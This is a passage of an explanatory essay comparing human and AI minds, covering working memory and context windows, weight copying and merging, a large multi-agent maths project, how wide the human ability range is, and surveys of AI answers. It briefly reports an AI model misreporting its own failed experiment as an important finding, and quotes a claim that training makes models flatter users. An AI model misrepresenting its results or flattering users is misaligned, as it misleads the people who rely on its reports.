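| Restoring an earlier state | impossible | exact, if somebody saved it |
| Editing | indirect, through teaching, drugs or surgery | direct changes to the stored numbers |
| Merging | none | possible for closely related models |
| Lifespan | up to about 120 years | seconds to days for one run, a year or more on sale, no fixed limit for a stored file |
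| Body and senses | always a body, usually the same senses | no body needed, and a choice of inputs |

Some rows are not clear-cut. People's senses vary, since some people are blind or deaf. Engineers choose a model's inputs when they build it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only text and images. But every person has a body, which neither model needs.

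Unlike a person's lifespan, a language model's can also mean several different periods. One run may last a few seconds. The model stays on sale for much longer. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives a launch date of 9 June 2026 and rules out withdrawal before 9 June 2027, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* also guarantees a year. After the model is withdrawn, its developer can keep the file and run it again decades later.

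### Four chunks and a million tokens

Working memory is what a person keeps ready for use at a given moment. It holds about three or four items, according to research reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026). An item can be a chunk, meaning several things a person has learned to treat as one. The letters IBM are one chunk for someone who knows the company and three for someone who doesn't. In one experiment, people who couldn't silently rehearse a list remembered about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a learned pair of words. Learning therefore makes chunks bigger but doesn't seem to make room for many more of them. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan suggest that working memory contains only pointers to contents stored in long-term memory.

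The nearest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window is 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 1 million for the model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Sizes vary even within one company. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million for different models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* gives a maximum of 256,000 for a family of models that anyone can download.

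A language model's million-token context window can't be compared with the four chunks of human working memory by dividing one number by the other, because the units differ. A token is often less than a word, while a single chunk can stand for a chess opening that took months to learn. The context window is also an exact record of the text, which makes it more like an open book than like working memory. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million is about 2,500 pages. A person with a book that long has to find the right page and read it again. In the standard design, a language model compares its current position with every earlier token and draws most on those that fit best, so it can connect page 3 with page 2,400 in one step. It can also miss the connection, because models don't always use everything in the window.

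### Why the same model can run many times

A language model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour. To produce a token, a computer turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, which leave the weights unchanged. The same weights can therefore run on a thousand computers at once, and a single chip can use them for many conversations, with a separate temporary record for each. An engineer who copies that record too can start two runs from the same point in a conversation. The two runs may then produce different text, because most systems choose each token partly at random.

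Human long-term memory seems to depend largely on the strength of the connections between neurons. The same connections also do the brain's processing, and they change as they do it. Nobody can measure them all in a living person, let alone reproduce them in someone else.

Saved files also let engineers pause a model for any length of time. Surgeons can do something similar to a person, but only briefly. For some heart operations, they cool the patient to about 18°C and stop blood flow for around half an hour. The brain's electrical activity disappears, and patients usually wake up with their memories intact. But a patient can only continue from the state in which the brain stopped, while engineers can return a model to a version saved last week, even if they have run or retrained it since.

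Direct editing is possible for the same reason. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a small part of a language model's weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A teacher could also convince a child of this, but only by telling the child something and relying on the child's brain to make the change.

### Why most models don't learn as they work

During training, a computer compares the model's output with a target, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. This takes several times as much computation per token as running the model. An ordinary conversation also rarely provides a reliable target, since a user may be pleased with a wrong answer.

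A company could train its model on conversations as they happen, but if all customers shared the same weights, one customer's private details might appear in another's answers. The model could also come to behave differently from the version that passed its safety tests, and new training can damage old skills. Giving each customer separate weights would prevent such leaks, but it would be expensive because one chip could no longer serve as many people with a single set of weights.

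These are practical obstacles, so future systems may learn continuously. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes Karpathy's complaint about then-current models: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." In 2026, models still generally didn't store what they were told in their weights. GPT-6 Astra's built-in knowledge stops at 30 April 2026, and anything later has to come from a search or from text it is given.

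### Merging weights and sharing knowledge

Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model and trains one on law and the other on medicine. The simplest way to merge them is to average each weight. Another is to start with the original model and add both sets of changes:

*w* = *w*<sub>0</sub> + (*w*<sub>law</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>) + (*w*<sub>medicine</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>)

If a weight starts at 0.5 and only the legal training changes it, to 0.6, the formula keeps the whole change and averaging keeps half. If medical training has moved the same weight to 0.4, the two changes cancel out under either method. So merging can lose some of what each model learned. But in 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several versions of an image-recognition system, trained separately from the same starting point, and the merged system was more accurate than the best single version.

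A very small network can show why the shared starting point matters. In network A, the first unit responds to cats and the second to dogs, and the output "miaow" depends on the first unit and "bark" on the second. Network B does the same job with the two units swapped. Both networks work perfectly, but if we average their weights, each unit responds equally to cats and dogs and each output depends equally on both units, so the merged network gives the same answer for either animal.

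Two human brains are more like two different models than two copies of one model, because their neurons don't match up one to one. The conjoined Hogan twins have a bridge between their brains, but it doesn't combine their memories. To share what they know, people have to put it into words, and the listener then has to learn it. This is slow and loses a lot of information, but it works between people with very different brains. Language models can also share knowledge through text, and that is mostly how they shared it in the largest known collaboration between them.

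### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can use tools and carry out a long series of steps.

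This comes to at most 10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company moved agents over from other problems during the run.

But 440 years of agents' combined work isn't the same as 440 years of one person's thought, partly because some ideas depend on earlier ones. If a proof needs 100 ideas, and each takes an hour and builds on the one before, the proof takes at least 100 hours, even with a million agents. A person with 440 years could follow a chain of thought thousands of times longer than one that fits into 88 hours. Extra agents help most when there are many separate approaches to try.

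Another reason is that agents running the same model tend to have the same ideas and the same blind spots. If 10,000 agents each estimate a number and their errors have a correlation of only 0.01, their average is as accurate as that of 99 independent agents, according to the effective sample size formula we used earlier for related minds. The formula applies to averaging estimates rather than searching for a proof, but agents searching for a proof also can't help one another find an idea that they all overlook. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches.

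A person would also change over 440 years, because each failure would affect how they saw the next problem. The agents' weights changed only when the company replaced the model, in the middle of the project, with a version that had received more training. The agents shared what they found as text. Nearly 100 of them first worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. This took about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years. The company then included their solution in the instructions for the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later it used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

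An hour of an agent's work is very different from an hour of a person's. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem in 880,000 agent-hours, which is nearly 150,000 tokens, or about 370 pages, per hour for each agent. They also sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens, so an agent wrote about 120 pages between messages on average. According to Live Science, the company estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, or about $17 per agent-hour.

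Clock speed is a poor guide to how fast a model thinks. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire. They think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. But the Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 41 tokens a second, perhaps a dozen times as fast as people talk. At that rate, a chip that ticks two billion times a second ticks about 50 million times per token. Engineers can change a model's speed, though. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token.

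### Different pressures

In his 2025 post *The space of minds*, Karpathy attributes many of the differences between animals and language models to the pressures that shaped them. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world and reproduce. He thinks this gave them a continuous sense of self, strong drives for power and status, and built-in reactions such as fear and disgust. Social animals also needed to understand allies and rivals. The same pressures acted on every human's ancestors, so it makes sense that all humans have a body to protect and a brain that is never paused and copied.

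Language models first learn to imitate human text, which Karpathy regards as the basis for everything else they do. Developers then reward them for solving particular kinds of problem, which encourages them to guess the task and how to score well on it. Companies also compare versions to see which keep more people coming back. Karpathy thinks this produces flattery, in a model that "deeply craves an upvote from the average user". He calls the whole process commercial evolution.

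The pressures on animals and AI systems also differ in the consequences of failure. Evolution favours all-round ability because an animal that is good at nearly everything but can't recognise a predator will soon die, whereas a language model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" can still succeed commercially.

The pressures Karpathy describes are a good reason to expect AI systems to differ from humans, but they don't show how large the differences are. A pressure favours certain behaviour without determining what kind of mind will produce it. The pressures on humans and AI systems also overlap. Salespeople and politicians, like AI systems, depend on the approval of strangers, so flattery is well within the human range.

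### Nine ways to exceed the human range

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could get more well-being than people do from the same resources. Most of these ways depend on changing something that biology keeps within narrow limits.

| Feature | Limit in humans | What a digital mind could have |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | nine months to make a helpless baby | exact copies of a mature mind, as fast as hardware allows |
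| Cost of living | food, housing and medical care | cheap computing and virtual goods |
| Subjective speed | the speed of neurons | years of experience in a day |
| Balance of pleasure and pain | boredom and hunger ration pleasure | lasting pleasure with little pain |
| Range of pleasure | pleasures may be weaker than the worst pains | pleasure as intense as torture is painful, or more so |
| Inexpensive preferences | many wants are hard to satisfy | a wish that at least fourteen stars exist |
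| Strength of preferences | the strength of human desires | far stronger desires, if anyone can find a common scale |
| Other goods in life | limited knowledge, virtue and friendship | superhuman amounts of each |
| Size of mind | about the size of one brain | anything from an insect's mind to more computing power than all of humanity has |

Evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no meal can add as many in the same time. Somebody designing a mind from scratch wouldn't have to copy this imbalance. This evolutionary argument is speculative, as its proponents acknowledge, and it assumes that stronger feelings go with stronger efforts to get or avoid something.

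Copying and speed already exist in some form in AI systems. The entries about pleasure and pain matter only if digital minds can feel, and nobody knows whether current AI systems do. So the list is better evidence of what engineers might be able to change than of what current systems are like.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that the paper seems to confuse how much one digital mind can benefit with how much a large number of them can benefit together. This distinction matters for the map of possible minds too, because ten thousand identical copies all belong at the same point and don't widen the range. But being copyable is itself a feature that no human mind has.

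### Notebooks, organisations and amnesia

Someone who holds the familiar-range view could reply that people already have most of these abilities with a little help. People use notebooks to remember more than a few chunks, and they form organisations to work on thousands of things at once. Some people with brain damage can't form new memories but can still hold a conversation.

The comparison between an AI model's notes and a person's notebook holds up fairly well. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 uses its own notes to improve its work on long tasks, as an accountant or a novelist might. But writing something down also changes the person who writes it, and a new run of a model has no memory of writing the notes an earlier run left. It reads them as a stranger would, though one with the same training and habits as the writer.

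Organisations are also a good comparison for large groups of agents. They divide work and send messages, and their knowledge can outlast any one member. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which resembles running a company. But no company can copy its best employee overnight, or replace its whole staff with better-trained versions of themselves mid-project. If we compare an organisation with a group of agents, we should compare a person with a single agent, and those two still differ in whether they can be copied, paused and restored.

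The most interesting comparison is with Henry Molaison, known for most of his life as H.M. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures became less severe, but *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that afterwards he could hold information for only about 30 seconds and couldn't store it permanently. He couldn't recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that his personality and general knowledge were intact.

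A patient called K.C. had similar problems after a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that his language and working memory were normal, and that his knowledge of facts learned before the accident was fairly well preserved. But he could not relive events from his own past or imagine new ones.

The important resemblance between these patients and a language model is that both have a large store of older knowledge and a temporary record of what is happening now, but can move almost nothing from the record to the store. The cases of Molaison and K.C. therefore show, independently of AI, that a mind can converse sensibly without forming lasting memories of the conversation.

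Molaison and a language model differ in how much their temporary record can hold. His held about half a minute, while a model's can hold 2,500 pages. Within one long conversation, a model can refer back to something from hours earlier, which he could not do. But if a conversation ends without leaving any notes, the next run retains nothing from it, whereas Molaison's experiences still left some traces. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received verbal instructions each time, so the skill depended partly on things he knew and could use at that moment. Even so, something in his brain had changed. He also learned the layout of his house by walking around it every day.

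Molaison's brain kept changing during the 55 years he lived after the operation. A language model's weights, by contrast, stay the same from its first conversation to its millionth unless its developer updates them.

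## How wide is the human range of ability compared with the range of machines?

Humans are alike in that none can be copied or paused, but they differ in ability. Some people can barely play chess and others play it for a living, and the question is how much of the full range of ability, including that of machines, this difference covers. If it covers little, an AI system that keeps improving should overtake the best people soon after the worst. If it covers a lot, AI systems may spend years within the human range.

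### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks the human range of ability is very narrow compared with the range of machines. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a line, with the last two side by side. He reasons that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ at most by small genetic adjustments, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is far more different from either of theirs.

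At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky that the drawing seemed wrong and that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky's candidates for the right-hand end are planet-sized computers and other inventions of science fiction, and he admits that fiction isn't evidence. His better argument for room above Einstein is that the human brain evolved for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers, so the human brain is probably far from the best possible brain for physics.

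In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, compares what people can do rather than their brains. It cites a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. In 1957, William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that on many tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best practitioner.

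AI Impacts claims only that the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it, and doesn't discuss how far ability could extend above it. So both sides could be right. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein might be most of the distance from a mouse to Einstein, and still be tiny compared with the distance from Einstein to the best possible mind.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the inference that human ability spans a narrow range because human brains are nearly identical. Runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Removing one small part can stop an engine, and a brain-dead person's brain can have much the same architecture as a living person's. Small differences in design can evidently cause large differences in performance, so we can't infer from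 anatomy how wide the range of ability is.

### How long did machines take to cross it?

AI Impacts proposed a test that uses the history of AI. For each task, it measures the time between when a machine first performed as well as a human beginner and when one first surpassed the best human. If the human range is a small part of the range of machines, that time should be short.

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
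|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1952 (a respectable amateur) | 1994 (beat the second-highest-rated player ever) | about 42 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | at least 30 years |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the most detailed record. Elo ratings are calculated from results, and a player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of the available points, or 91% for a lead of 400. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a beginner's rating as about 800 and the highest human rating on record as 2882. A program by Alex Bernstein reached about 800 in 1957, though that figure comes from a graph whose source AI Impacts couldn't find. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but no program's rating passed the human record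 until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902.

That is an average gain of about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, so programs had gained about 47 points a year since leaving the human range. The comparison is rough, because programs and people get their ratings from different pools of opponents, but it doesn't suggest that programs improved faster within the human range than beyond it.

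Progress in Go looks more sudden. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts the long period of earlier improvement with the last stage, in which programs went within six months from never having won a professional game to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Whether the crossing counts as slow or fast depends on whether it is measured from beginner or professional level.

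The same problem affects the shortest time in the table. In the photograph task, a person or program makes five guesses at what a picture contains and gets it right if one of them is correct. The categories include over a hundred breeds of dog, so practice helps a lot. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner's level at 81%, the median score of five people who tried the task. AlexNet passed that in 2012 with 84.7%. In 2015 another program scored 95.5%, slightly better than the 94.9% of the best trained person on record. But the five people's scores ranged from 74% to 89%. The crossing starts in 2011 and lasts four years if we use the lowest score as the beginner's level, but starts in 2014 and lasts one year if we use the highest.

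### What does a crossing time measure?

How long machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast they improve as well as how wide the range is. Chess programmers in 1957 had very slow computers, and they spent part of the next 49 years waiting for faster ones. Researchers working on photograph labelling had a large public dataset and a yearly contest. So the fact that machines took 49 years to cross the human range in chess and three in photograph labelling doesn't show that people vary sixteen times as much at chess.

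The comparison also depends on the scale. In the photograph task, the best trained person scored 94.9%, about 14 points above the median beginner. Because a percentage can't exceed 100, no machine could beat that person by more than 5.1 points. On this scale the human range looks large compared with everything above it, however good machines become. Elo has no fixed limit, although ratings may level off as programs approach perfect play, because two perfect players can't beat each other.

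The test also doesn't match Yudkowsky's claim. He compares two brains, but chess beginners and champions differ largely in how much they have practiced. Magnus Carlsen went from beginner to the human record with one brain. AI Impacts concedes that general intelligence might behave differently from narrow skills because training affects it less.

Researchers also often lack the data to apply the test. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a project that set out to apply it to more tasks but changed direction. This was partly because some programs had faced only experts, so nobody can say when those programs passed the level of a beginner.

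Even with these weaknesses, the test is good evidence against the prediction that machines will always go from mediocre to superhuman almost at once, because in three board games they took decades. It is much weaker evidence about how wide the human range is.

### Crossings in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems have improved much faster on some tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that the best language models could barely win the deck-building strategy game *Slay the Spire* at its basic difficulty in the spring of 2026. Six months later, the best models won more than nine games in ten, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

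The models are still well inside the human range at the hardest difficulty, where the best one won 20% of its games and top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is nearly a decade old, so the models may have learned about it from the internet. In a sequel released in 2026, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top players. AI seems to have crossed most of the human range in half a year if we measure only the basic game, but to have barely started if we measure only the hardest setting.

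AI systems are crossing the human range more slowly in paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system's result is at least as good as a professional's on 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. When the index came out in late 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the time between the two results at eight months. The index compares AI systems only with professionals, so it can't show when they passed a beginner, who might also fail most of the projects.

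Other results put AI systems at or beyond the top of the human range. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to discover, it scored 99.9% and used moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But when Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published, the best attempt achieved only 15% of that method's gain.

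GPT-6 Astra is far better than nearly everyone at mathematics but worse than the best players at a card game. We would need a single scale of ability to say where it stands overall.

### Why psychologists can use one scale for people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern across nearly all mental tests. They summarise it with factor analysis, which in its simplest form writes a person's score on test *j* as

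*x<sub>j</sub>* = *λ<sub>j</sub>g* + *u<sub>j</sub>*

Here *g* is the general factor, a single number for each person. The loading *λ<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and *u<sub>j</sub>* is the part of the score specific to that test. If all scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.7 have a correlation of 0.49. In a typical set of tests, *g* accounts for somewhat less than half of the differences between people.

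The general factor needn't be a single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations between test scores appear if people have many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a large selection of them, because any two tests then draw on some of the same abilities.

AI systems show a similar pattern. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, on which larger models tended to score higher. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described them better than one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that models differed mainly in general capability across a wide set of benchmarks. The second-largest difference was in what he called "Claudiness", a tendency,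 typical of Anthropic's Claude models, to do well at long tasks with tools and less well at mathematics and vision.

These results don't show that models and people have a general factor for the same reason. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Comparing a small model from 2023 with a large one from 2024 is like comparing children of different ages. The newer model was usually trained with more computing power and data, which raise all its scores even if the skills are unrelated inside it. Developers also try to improve many benchmark results at the same time. Psychologists avoid the effect of age by comparing people of the same age. AI researchers could compare models that had equal amounts of training, or train a model in one skill and see whether its other skills improve.

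Many public models are also modified versions of a few originals, so 591 models may contain far fewer than 591 independent cases, just as related species are not independent cases in Felsenstein's argument.

Like any comparison between people, factor analysis leaves out the abilities that nearly everybody has. A person who scores well on vocabulary can almost certainly find a cup in a cluttered kitchen and pick it up, but a machine with the same score might not be able to do either.

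### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single scale of intelligence altogether. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and no correct way to list or weight them. Any formula that gives a system one score therefore has alternatives that are about as plausible and give very different scores.

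Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose asking how familiar an intelligence is instead. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same mental mechanisms. Familiarity is a matter of degree and depends on who "we" are. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to most people than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. They consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far. They expect it to be superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, and sometimes to make errors that few people would make.

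An AI system that scores high on an IQ test may still lack the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people. But a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that it lacks them, since people also fall for optical illusions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works best when each of two systems is better at something. If one system did better at every task, it would rank higher under any set of positive weights. They think AI is unlikely to surpass people at every task as long as its architecture differs from ours. A different architecture is a reason to expect different strengths, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep any. Chess programs choose their moves very differently from grandmasters, yet there is no longer any type of position in which a grandmaster could expect to outplay the best programs over a match.

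### A job at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with ordinary office work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and planning experiments. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without help. People graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

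*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper still considers this a failure, because a manager would have sent back every piece of work. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow. The models were better at coding and data analysis, and Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

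Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the staff standard. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

The index can also hide differences between benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167.

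Epoch's results show how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose we rate GPT-6 Astra and an Epoch employee on only the hardest FrontierMath problems and Epoch's tasks. Astra scores 98 on the mathematics and 65 on the tasks. The employee scores 100 on the tasks and, we'll assume, 0 on the mathematics. If mathematics counts for a share *w* of the total, Astra gets 65 + 33*w* and the employee gets 100 − 100*w*. Astra is more intelligent on this measure only if *w* is above about 26%, and nothing about Astra or the employee determines the right value of *w*.

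### Level and profile

For well-measured skills, the evidence on level of ability favours Hofstadter over Yudkowsky's drawing. People differ enough at chess, Go and *Slay the Spire* for machines to be recognisably better than some and worse than others for a long time, or at least for several versions of a model. We don't yet know how much room there is above the best humans, and the drawing could still be right about that.

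Two minds with the same average ability can have completely different profiles of strengths. Human profiles can be very uneven. Some people can name the day of the week for any date in several centuries but have a serious cognitive disability, and the philosopher Susan Schneider calls chatbots "savant systems" by analogy with them. A defender of the familiar-range view could fairly add that a brilliant mathematician who draws bad charts is nothing unusual, but the breadth of Astra's mathematics is unusual. The hardest FrontierMath problems come from many specialities, and no mathematician could expect to solve nearly all of them.

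Minds can therefore be at least as uneven in ability as human minds are, and current AI systems already seem to be more uneven. This matters most to people who judge an AI system by what the same result would mean in a person. Anyone who could solve those problems would almost certainly notice that an experiment had failed because of its settings. An employer who had seen only the mathematics could therefore reasonably trust that person with the experiment, but would be wrong to trust Astra on the same evidence.

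## Do AI systems answer and err within the human range?

Suppose a class of students and a group of AI systems both average 70% on an exam. The students' scores might range from 30% to 100% while every AI system scores close to 70%, and the AI systems might fail on questions that all the students find easy. To test the familiar-range view on behaviour, we therefore need to know whether AI systems give humanlike typical answers, vary in their answers as much as people, and make mistakes on the same questions as people. So far the evidence supports the view fairly well on typical answers, poorly on variation, and only sometimes on mistakes.

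### Games and surveys

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), one of the largest early comparisons, tested two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on economic games. It used data from 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games, and from 19,719 who had taken a personality test. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to somebody else. Each chatbot played each role 30 times, in separate sessions and for imaginary money.

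GPT-4's personality scores were ordinary, falling between the 32nd and 63rd percentiles of human scores on all five traits. In the games, both chatbots mostly made choices that some people also make, but they were unusually generous. GPT-4 always split the money equally in the dictator game, and neither chatbot ever kept all of it, as many people do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round 92% of the time, compared with 45% for people.

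Mei and colleagues then drew one choice by a chatbot and one by a random person, and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4's choice was more common in 45% of the draws and less common in 31%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 seemed more human than a person by this measure because the test rewards typical choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, 55% of people betray their partner, so a program that always did so would win 45% of the draws and tie the rest, though no group of people is that uniform. The test can show whether a chatbot's choices are common among people, but not whether they vary as people's do.

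People in different countries also give different answers, so it matters which people an AI system resembles. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family and politics. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in places such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers matched GPT's (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries).

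They found a similar pattern in a test of reasoning style that involves choosing which two of three things go together. Given shampoo, hair and a beard, some people pair hair with the beard because both are the same kind of thing, and others pair hair with shampoo because people use shampoo on hair. GPT's preference for pairing by kind was closest to that of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

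GPT's answers are closer to those of people in the United States than to those of people in Ethiopia, but that doesn't make them close to American answers. Atari and colleagues also broke down the differences between countries into separate statistical dimensions, and GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth largest. A system can give answers that are each within the normal range but combine them in a way that no population does, just as many people are two metres tall and many weigh 50 kilograms, but hardly anybody is both.

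Newer models also have unusual values. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 models. Most were secular and individualistic, which put them far from most countries, but they were also surprisingly far from one another.

Models seem to be better at reproducing people's average answers than those of individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared a model's average answers with people's on 133 survey items and found a correlation of 0.77. But giving the model a richer description of a particular person didn't enable it to reproduce that person's answers. Its errors also tended to be largest on the items where people disagreed most, as would happen if it gave everybody roughly the average answer.

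### How much do the answers vary?

Both chatbots that Mei and colleagues tested made a narrower range of choices than people did. As the researchers recognise, this is weak evidence that AI systems vary less than people, because they compared 30 runs of each chatbot with single choices by tens of thousands of people. A person who played the dictator game 30 times might also make much the same choice each time. A fairer test would use many different models, or one model answering in the roles of many different people.

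*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models play the roles of various people and answer questionnaires about work, with instructions not to give merely respectable answers. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers was 55% of the human figure on one questionnaire and 47% on the other. Halving the spread almost eliminates unusual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, about one person in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the average. With the same average and half the spread, only about one simulated person in 16,000 would be that far from it.

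Open-ended tasks, such as writing a slogan, have no scale on which to measure the spread of answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how similar the answers were, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. Two texts that are nearly the same have a similarity close to 1. The team gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

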